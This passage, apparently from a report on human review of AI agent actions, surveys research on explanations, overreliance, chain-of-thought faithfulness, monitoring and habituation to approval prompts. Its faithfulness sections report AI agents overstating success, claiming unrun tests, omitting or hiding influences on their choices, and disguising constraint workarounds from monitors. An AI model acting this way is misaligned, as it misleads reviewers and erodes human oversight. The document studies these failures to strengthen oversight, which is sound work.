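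The result doesn't apply to an effects report that gives the reviewer facts they lacked. A reviewer can't tell from the command `python remove_test_accounts.py` alone that 310 invoices will disappear. An ideal reasoner with the script and the entire database could work this out, and for a real person with both, the report would only save hours of work. The earlier experiment with four approval interfaces is consistent with this distinction, since most of the drop in unsafe approvals came with added facts, and the benefit of rearranging them was uncertain.

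The agent's stated reasons can also give the reviewer new facts, because the agent has often read files that the reviewer hasn't. A reason such as "I took the naming rule from the 2021 setup guide" would be useful if true, but the reviewer has to take it on trust unless the request also includes the passage.

Guo and colleagues also estimate the possible gain from using information better before anyone runs an experiment. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease scores 1, a biopsy that finds nothing scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. Using hospital records, they estimate that perfect use of the patient's information would raise the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without it. Similar past patients provided more of that information than feature-importance scores did, but both provided far less than the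 total, so a doctor would still have to look at the X-ray.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let a person verify the recommendation. An account of how the AI reached its answer usually doesn't make that possible.

They compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. If an AI says that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check that. If the AI also draws the route, the person only has to follow the line and make sure it doesn't cross any walls.

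Highlighting source text can help a reviewer check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If the question is where Einstein was born, the AI can highlight a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, and the reviewer can check the answer by reading that sentence. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the AI can highlight the opening praise for the special effects even though the critic goes on to call the film terrible. To catch that mistake, the reviewer has to read the whole review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

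Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 5 of them, the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer, and in all 5 the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining 3 they did, but they also did when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known, which weakens this evidence. Still, the first 5 results all come from tasks (mazes, trivia and questions about texts) where a person can recognize a right answer on seeing the support for it. Two of them also used interactive explanations, which current approval prompts rarely offer.

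A check often settles a question only if it comes out one way. A route that crosses a wall is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. Similarly, a reviewer who spots Contest Travel among the 30 names knows that the script is wrong, but one who recognizes none of the names can't be sure that it is right.

Claims that compare options are harder to verify. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that recommends the nearest of three exits and draws the route to it. They expect the drawing to help little, because the person can't tell whether another exit is closer without seeing all three routes. If an agent says that its script is the *safest* way to remove the test accounts, the reviewer needs to see what the alternatives would do.

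### 731 people and a maze

The most direct evidence on the effort of checking comes from five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who had 731 people recruited online find the way out of mazes with an AI's help. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct. The simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw a highlighted route, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

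The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Among people who saw only the answer, overreliance was higher in 25-by-25 mazes than in 10-by-10 mazes. Highlighting the route made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance in 50-by-50 mazes. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In a small maze, checking the highlighted route takes about as long as finding the exit without it, but in a large maze checking is much faster.

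Vasconcelos and colleagues then varied the explanation and the reward:

- When they replaced the highlighted route with written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers, about as many as people who saw no explanation at all.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version.
- When they raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, overreliance fell.
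- When they let people give up part of their pay in return for an explanation, people gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted route than for the written directions. In real money this was about two cents.

The written directions contain the same information as the highlighted route, and both describe a maze that is already on the screen. By Proposition 1, an ideal reasoner wouldn't need either. People did better with the route because finding mistakes took less effort.

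The mazes favored explanations, however, because every wrong answer came with a visible sign of the error that anyone could recognize. A script that deletes a real customer shows no such sign unless somebody has listed the accounts that have made payments. The stakes were also tiny. If the result for bonuses carries over, higher stakes should make people check more, but the experiments can't show whether this applies to a reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on the answer.

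### Explanations that make people agree

Most explanations in the older research are much harder to use than a line through a maze. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test.

The study used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because most earlier experiments had used an AI that was much more accurate. With a very accurate AI, anything that makes people agree with it more often also makes them more accurate. In one of those earlier experiments, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI alone 87%. People who saw the AI's answers and explanations were right 75% of the time, so the explanations seemed to help, but the AI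 was still more accurate on its own.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the same experiment and found that highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by about 7. At least some of the benefit probably didn't come from the explanation's content.

When Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as the people it was helping, most of the apparent benefit of explanations disappeared. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted reached 88%. Adding an explanation, even one written by a person, didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the tasks.

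Two opposing effects roughly cancel out in the averages. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews people found easy, so participants may have noticed them and learned to trust the AI less.

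Bansal and colleagues also tried an *adaptive* explanation, which gave arguments for only the AI's answer when its confidence was high and for both answers when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. The AI was sometimes confident and wrong, and in those cases people saw only the argument for the wrong answer. The same could happen with an agent that has misunderstood what a test account is, since it will usually be confident too.

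Vasconcelos and colleagues think these results fit their account, because reading a highlighted review takes about as much effort as judging the review, so the explanation doesn't make checking any easier. That seems right for the reviews, but it doesn't explain why people became *worse* when the AI erred. They probably did so because an explanation is also an argument, and people sometimes find arguments for wrong answers convincing.

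Showing people how a model works can make them worse at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people saw models that behaved identically but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their inner workings were visible. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A developer who adds every available fact to an approval request could cause the same problem.

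A smaller experiment found neither harm nor benefit from explanations. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, had 300 people predict either a person's income bracket or whether a defendant would reoffend. The AI's prediction improved accuracy on income, and an explanation added no significant gain. Of the 200 people who had the AI's help, only 14 outperformed it. Ten of them had seen predictions alone, and four had also seen explanations.

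### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes 370 effect sizes because many of the experiments had several conditions, each of which could contribute a comparison. Later work sometimes misreports the 370 effect sizes as 370 studies.

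On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation or showed its confidence made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

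A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses AI agents to find papers, extract their results and update the estimate as new research appears. It estimates the shortfall against the better of the two at 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52), so more recent experiments haven't overturned the main finding.

The result for explanations supports only limited conclusions. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded whether an explanation was present, so they grouped a drawn route through a maze with a list of feature weights. The effects also varied enormously between experiments, and there were too few experiments to test whether explanations work with some kinds of AI and not others. If most of the explanations that researchers test don't let people check the AI's answer, as Fok and Weld's list suggests, we should expect an average effect near zero even if the explanations that do allow checking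 work well. But the result does rule out the idea that almost any explanation will improve people's decisions.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. They guess that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

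A reviewer can lower average accuracy and still be well worth having if they stop the most harmful mistakes. These experiments mostly measured accuracy, which counts every mistake the same, so they don't show that a very capable agent would be better off without a reviewer. In the earlier table of invented reviewers, the one who approved everything made slightly more correct decisions than the one who read the requests. But if each harmful approval deducts 20 points, the one who read the requests scores 81 − 60 = 21, and the one who approved everything scores −110.

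### When nobody can check the answer

Some recommendations are impractical to verify. No explanation can settle whether a defendant will reoffend, since the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened. An explanation may still expose a glaring error, as in Fok and Weld's example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. But they think such cases are rare, because an AI often makes a bad decision for a plausible reason. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a reviewer who spots the flaw may then reject a correct answer.

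The usual definition of overreliance is awkward for these tasks. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the AI recommends approving both, and one borrower later defaults. By that definition, approving one loan was appropriate and approving the other was overreliance, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld propose judging the strategy instead, so that people rely on an AI appropriately when they defer to it in cases where it is more likely than they are to be right.

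To follow that strategy, a person has to know how reliable the AI is on cases like the current one. A note that an AI often fails on a certain kind of case doesn't show whether the current recommendation is right, but it can lead people to use their own knowledge. Guo and colleagues therefore disagree with Fok and Weld and reject verifiability as a general test of whether an explanation is useful.

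One experiment supports showing reviewers similar past cases. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 participants predicted either a person's income bracket or profession. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then later saw them again with the AI's prediction, which was wrong in 6 of the 16. For half of the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature or word counted toward the prediction. For the other half, it showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

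| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with the AI and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with the AI and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Similar cases helped partly by showing when the AI was unreliable on that kind of case. If it had been wrong about both similar cases, most participants became suspicious of its current prediction. Participants could also look at the current case before the examples, whereas the highlighted words drew their attention immediately. One participant said the highlights made them "think less".

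The difference was largest when people had first judged a profession correctly and then saw a wrong prediction from the AI. They ended up with the right answer 75% of the time when shown similar cases and 41% when shown highlighted words. When the AI was right and the person had first been wrong, highlighted words worked better, with people switching to the right answer 72% of the time, compared with 58% for similar cases.

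These are exploratory results from a small group of mostly technical people, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on similar cases is mixed. But the idea would be easy to try with agents. An approval request could show the last two clean-up scripts that resembled this one, and whether anyone had to restore data afterwards. That wouldn't verify the 1,240 deletions, but a reviewer who learned that both earlier scripts had removed real customers would check this one much more carefully.

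### Thinking before reading the advice

A developer can change when people see an explanation instead of changing the explanation itself. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that make people think before they accept advice. A person might have to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, or wait for the AI's answer to appear. These designs reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations alone did.

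These designs have considerable drawbacks. People tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs also made people less likely to follow *correct* advice. The designs probably work in part because agreeing with the AI no longer saves much time if the person has to do the work anyway.

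Reviewers can't judge a shell command before seeing it, but they can commit to an expectation about it. The request could prompt the reviewer for a rough estimate of the number of test accounts before showing how many accounts match. A reviewer who answers "a couple of hundred" and then sees 1,240 has a reason to investigate, which they might not have had if they had read the agent's figure first. Reviewers seem unlikely to tolerate this for every command, so it would have to be reserved for the few that matter.

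A second opinion can also keep reviewers from agreeing too easily with an AI. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had people judge film reviews with an AI's recommendation and, in some conditions, another person's opinion. In an experiment with 428 people, always showing the second opinion reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Results were similar in a further experiment with 516 people, whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI. Underreliance increased because second opinions often disagreed with the AI when it was right.

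In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked overrelied less on the AI without underrelying more, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. This result is less certain than the others because people who ask for help may differ from people who don't, even after Lu and colleagues matched them with comparable participants. Still, it suggests that a second model's assessment of an agent's action might be more useful when shown on request than when always on the screen. If the second model flags many harmless actions, people will mostly learn to reject good proposals or to ignore the flags.

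### Language models and links to sources

Most of the experiments so far used small classifiers, whose explanations were highlighted words or lists of weights. A language model writes fluent reasons, which could be easier to check or more persuasive. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on language models by Kim and colleagues. Explanations tended to increase people's reliance on the model's answers, whether those answers were correct or not. Sources that people could check reduced reliance on incorrect answers and supported reliance on correct ones. This closely matches the older pattern, since the sources gave people a way to check the answer, as the route through the maze did.

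Martin-Boyle and colleagues made the links between claims and sources much finer. Their system, PaperTrail, splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows what the answer left out. They compared it with an ordinary interface that links sentences to passages in the sources, as many commercial products do.

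The participants were 26 researchers and engineers from NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with each interface. One task was a synthesis of four papers on Mars exploration, and the other was a defense of one paper against imagined critics. The main results were:

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
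| Reliance (1 means the draft stayed unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

People trusted the model significantly less with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations, but they changed the drafts no more. The differences in reliance and confidence were well within what chance could produce. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more also edited less, but with PaperTrail, trust no longer predicted how much they edited.

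Lack of time was a large part of the reason. Participants had a target of about twenty minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half of them mentioned time as an obstacle. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Several also found the screen cluttered. PaperTrail gave people more evidence, but following it up was still a lot of work because the papers were unfamiliar and 11 to 16 pages long. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' framework, PaperTrail may have made the benefit of checking more obvious without reducing the effort enough.

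Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how much of the draft people changed, not how many errors they fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-grained links fail to help people catch mistakes. Someone who checked ten claims and found them all sound would get the same result as someone who checked none. One participant made no edits but asked the system questions to test its accuracy. With only 26 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in editing.

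However, the fall in trust alone is a poor sign that an explanation is helping. A developer might add evidence links to an approval request, find in a survey that reviewers had become more skeptical of the agent, and conclude too soon that the links were helping them catch mistakes. It would be better to slip in some proposals with known mistakes, then count how many of these the reviewers approve and how many good proposals they reject.

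## Whether the AI's stated reasons are true

The agent might justify its script for deleting 1,240 accounts by writing, "These accounts match the naming pattern for test data." A reviewer can check whether the accounts match the pattern, but will find it much harder to check whether the agent picked them for that reason or just used the first rule that ran without an error. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an AI's stated reasons match what produced its choice.

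### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating each from all the text so far. It produces both commands and explanations this way. When the model explains a command it has already proposed, the command is part of the text it is continuing, and a plausible justification fits that text whether or not it describes the calculation that led to the command.

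Many current models also write out their working before they answer. This text, the *chain of thought*, has a better claim to be the real reason, because the model calculates its answer partly from it. But Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can mislead:

- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it.
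- The model may need the extra tokens to do its calculation, although the words don't describe that calculation.
- The model may encode information in its choice of words, so that the text looks innocent to a reader.

Even when a model's stated reasoning does lead to its answer, it can leave out something that influenced the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that a model makes many small choices as it reasons, and that information it never mentions can bias each one. For example, if a prompt suggests that the answer is B, the model may give slightly more weight to every point in B's favor. Each step looks reasonable, so a reader checking the logic won't find a gap.

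### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up a model's real reason, so they plant one and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a procedure that works like this for a medical question with four options:

1. Ask the model the question alone. It picks C.
2. Ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, which is wrong.
3. If the model now picks B, count the hint as having influenced it. Otherwise, set the case aside.
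4. Have another model, the judge, read the reasoning. If it relies on the professor's opinion, it is faithful. If it gives only medical arguments for B, it isn't.

The score is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Written hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Across types of hint, it was lowest (35.5%) for statements that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

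The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that a suggested answer or a pattern in the example questions could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied it to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

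These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the judge more lenient. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a project at the safety organization Redwood Research, also failed to reproduce the 39%. Using a recent Claude model as the judge gave a much higher faithfulness figure for DeepSeek-R1, while using an older judge on the same transcripts gave a figure close to the published one.

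All thirty models in the Redwood project, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, sometimes followed a wrong hint. The newest GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely mentioned the hints. However, the developers of many newer models release only a summary of the reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may have appeared in the full reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. When models had room to write more, they mentioned hints far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The paper also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning, much as the nudging account predicts. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning fake, but it doesn't help a reviewer much, because if the agent took its deletion rule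 from an outdated guide and never mentions the guide, the reviewer won't know to question it.

### A stray remark about an airline

Exam questions with planted answers are far from most agents' work. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tried more ordinary decisions, such as which flight to book or which software library to use. They added a detail that was irrelevant to the stated criteria, such as a passing remark that people had criticized one airline's labor practices. If the model changed its choice, they asked a judge model whether its reasoning showed the influence of the remark. The judge knew exactly which remark to look for. The table gives the share of changed decisions in which the judge found the influence, averaged over seven models:

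| How the model received the detail | Everyday choices | Coding libraries |
|---|---|---|
| As a passing remark | 16% | 93% |
| As a remark, with a developer's instruction to focus on practical or engineering matters | 5% | 57% |
| With an order to act on it and hide having done so | 62% | 94% |

On everyday choices, models told to hide the influence revealed it more often than models without that instruction, because the instruction itself tended to appear in their reasoning. The 93% figure for coding libraries is encouraging for code reviewers, but it covers only eight tasks, and choosing a library lends itself to discussing the alternatives.

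The middle row shows that, on everyday choices, the instruction to focus on practical factors barely reduced how often the remark changed the decision, but removed most of the evidence of the remark's influence from the reasoning. A company that tells its agent to justify every action on technical grounds may get the same decisions with more technical justifications.

### Invented reasons, omitted reasons and false reports

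An *invented* reason is one that played no part in the choice. Models can invent reasons even when no one has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that models asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. A reviewer who asks an agent why its script is safe will probably get a good argument, but might have got an equally good one for the opposite view.

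An *omitted* reason is one that mattered but isn't stated. A reviewer usually sees only the agent's final message, which omits far more than its chain of thought does. When a hint had changed the answer, Young found words referring to it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) similarly analyzed 10,506 answers influenced by a hint and found that 55.4% acknowledged it only in the chain of thought, and 11.8% acknowledged it nowhere. Some of these omissions may be harmless brevity, since nobody had asked for a list of influences. But asking may not help, because earlier researchers documented models that denied seeing any hint while using it in their answers, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026).

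A *false report* is an untrue or unsupported claim about work the agent has done. A claim such as "All tests pass" is often the main argument for approving a code change, and a reviewer can check it against a record more easily than they can check the agent's motive. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of the work. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

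To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues studied another 339 claims that users had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. Some claims fit more than one category:

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after 225 tests passed, although the agent had sent the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "All clean", based on output that showed only that a check had run |
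| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | Blaming one component for an audio player's silence without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", when the healthy server was still running the old version |

Outright fabrication was uncommon. Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what a particular action had changed. In most cases, the agent had done real work but claimed more than that work supported. A reviewer who opened the test log in the first example would have seen 225 real passes and felt reassured. To catch the mistake, they would have had to check the repository where the change was supposed to arrive. The sample includes only claims that users noticed, so it probably underrepresents subtler errors.

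Admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, although it had never run that version of the file. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer should trust "I couldn't test the billing system" more than "everything works".

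Newer models may make fewer false reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to get models to misrepresent their work, for instance by reporting checks they never ran. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

Software can also check a report before the reviewer reads it. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record, guided by the kinds of error in the table. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. One of FaithDetector's false alarms was a claim that an installation had created a file. The installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, but nobody had checked that the file was there. The model had accepted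 this claim when given the simpler request.

### Longer explanations and more confident readers

Reviewers tend to judge an explanation partly by features that have little to do with its truth. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions, each with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were correct.

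In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When explanations were worded less certainly for answers with a low internal probability in the model, people's confidence became more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

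The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The participants lacked expertise in most of the exam subjects, so they had little besides the explanation to go on, and experts might be harder to sway. But there is no obvious reason why better-written explanations from newer models would sway non-experts less. The result is also consistent with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, in which explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers.

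Length isn't a sign of faithfulness either. The 2025 Anthropic study found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, while Young found no consistent relationship across the 12 models. Two sentences of reasons are therefore better than two paragraphs in an approval request, and one of those sentences should cover what the agent is unsure about. It is less clear how to apply the matched wording to an agent, because a 200-line script has no single probability to read off, as a one-letter answer does.

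### Why reviewers should see some reasons anyway

A stated reason can help a reviewer even if it isn't what drove the choice. If the agent writes, "I took 'test accounts' to include the sales team's demo accounts," the reviewer can compare that with what they meant by the instruction and reject the script, without knowing what went on inside the model. A record of the script's effects would reveal the misunderstanding less directly. Similarly, if the agent states a doubtful assumption, such as "the 2021 naming guide still applies", anyone who knows that the naming rules have since changed can correct it.

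Reasons can also reveal a bad intention. The best evidence for this comes from research on *monitoring*, in which a second model reads a chain of thought to detect misbehavior. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organization METR argues that a chain of thought can be useful without containing everything relevant to a decision, as long as it contains enough for developers to monitor the model in practice. METR suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks requiring memory or planning. If the model can't do something harmful without working it out on the scratchpad, the evidence will probably appear there.

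Two experiments support this. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models with simple hints and with hints that required calculation. All 11 followed simple hints without disclosing them, and did so more often than they would have chosen those answers by chance. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest, according to the post's model-by-model results. But models followed the hints that required calculation hardly more often than chance.

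Duzan and Stickland also made some of their remarks harder to use. They replaced a direct statement about an airline with a chain of facts, for example that a licensed operator runs the airline, a contractor handles its baggage, and the contractor withheld overtime pay. The judge then found the influence in 51% of changed everyday choices, up from 12% for the same remarks in simple form. The two strongest Claude models in the experiment didn't have to write out the connection until the chain reached 15 links, compared with 6 for the others.

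This suggests that the protection will weaken as models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and there are signs that it already has. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks with no chain of thought than earlier models could, and that its reasoning is often shorter and less informative. In one coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning described a workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra's often presented similar workarounds as normal code organization. Monitors that read the reasoning still performed substantially better in OpenAI's tests than monitors that saw only actions.

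A monitor could read the whole chain of thought and show the reviewer any sentence that reveals a doubt, an assumption or a plan to get around a restriction. This would be more practical than having reviewers read chains of thought themselves, because a typical one in Young's tests ran from about 800 to 3,800 tokens, depending on the model, for a single multiple-choice question. A chain of thought with no such sentence would be only weak evidence that the action is safe.

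### Reading the model's internal state

Researchers are also trying to study the model without relying on what it writes. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*, which contain some information that never appears in its writing. Two recent methods turn activations into ordinary language.

An *Activation Oracle* is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained such models on questions with known answers and found that they matched or outperformed the best existing methods on model-auditing tests.

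A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two models (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The first describes an activation in a short English text, without needing a question, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, which encourages descriptions that carry information about the activation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in large models' activations. In audits before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find that the model sometimes represented being in a test without writing that it was.

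At the moment of approval, a tool like this could check the agent's stated reasons against something other than the agent's own text. The software might query an oracle about whether the agent had registered that some of the 1,240 accounts belong to real customers. If it had, and it mentioned no doubts in its request, that would be a strong reason to hold the script.

But the evidence so far comes from audits and benchmarks, not from people deciding on an agent's actions, and the methods introduce errors. According to *From Correlation to Cause*, the autoencoders' descriptions are sometimes wrong about the text the model has read, and further training doesn't make these errors rarer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that can't detect particular concepts, so an oracle may answer "no" even when the concept is present. The methods also require access to a model's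 activations, which a company that rents a model from a developer usually lacks.

A fluent description of an AI's internal state may persuade a reviewer just as a fluent reason does, and it is even harder to check. For now, these methods seem better suited to flagging actions for closer review than to supplying explanations in the approval request.

### Records for facts, the AI for its assumptions

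The improved request for the 1,240 deletions left out the agent's argument for the script, and the evidence on faithfulness mostly supports that choice. But the request should include how the agent understood the instruction, what it assumed and what it doubts, since no log reliably contains these. The sources divide like this:

| What the reviewer needs to know | Source | How the request could put it |
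|---|---|---|
| What the script deletes | Trial run | "Recorded: 1,240 accounts and 310 invoices removed" |
| Whether the backup works | Log of the restoration | "Recorded: last night's backup restored in full" |
| How the agent understood the task | The agent | "According to the AI: demo accounts count as test accounts" |
| What it took for granted | The agent | "According to the AI: the 2021 naming guide still applies" |
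| What it is unsure of | The agent, plus gaps in the record | "According to the AI: 30 accounts may be real. Not recorded: effect on the billing system" |

The labels matter because the agent could write all five entries in the same confident style. If the agent claims that the backup works, the software should show the log instead, or mark the claim as unconfirmed if there is no log. The reviewer can't confirm what the agent assumed, such as whether it really relied on the 2021 guide, but can say that the guide is out of date, which is enough reason to stop the script.

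## What happens when reviewers face many requests

A good approval request helps only if the reviewer reads it. At the median speeds in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a developer with 50 requests a day would need 28 minutes with the consequence view and 14 with the conventional prompt. Many employers could accept the extra 14 minutes if the developer read the fiftieth request as carefully as the first. The experiment did not test this, because each volunteer made only 12 decisions, and research on computer warnings suggests that attention drops considerably over longer periods.

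### Habituation to warnings

*Habituation* is the loss of attention to a prompt that someone has seen many times. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory from psychology. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. They automatically compare later warnings with that model, and if a new one looks similar, they rely on the model instead of examining the warning.

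Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation, which affects attention, from habit, which is a learned action such as clicking "allow" whenever a box appears. People don't notice habituation happening, so a reviewer can intend to read every request and still fail to take in the fiftieth. In a brain-scanning experiment reported in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that habituation starts early, with a dramatic drop in the response of visual areas by the second time people saw a warning.

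To see whether this changes behavior, Vance and colleagues had 102 students download and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The apps came from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The students had been told to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had passed a quiz on the list. They saw fewer than five warnings a day. They refused 87% of the risky apps at first but only 64% by the end.

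A lack of information can't explain this decline, because the students knew what to look for and the warning stated it plainly. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that habituation may not be the only cause, though. None of the risky apps did any harm, so the students may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Reviewers of AI agents could easily conclude the same, since most of what they approve turns out fine.

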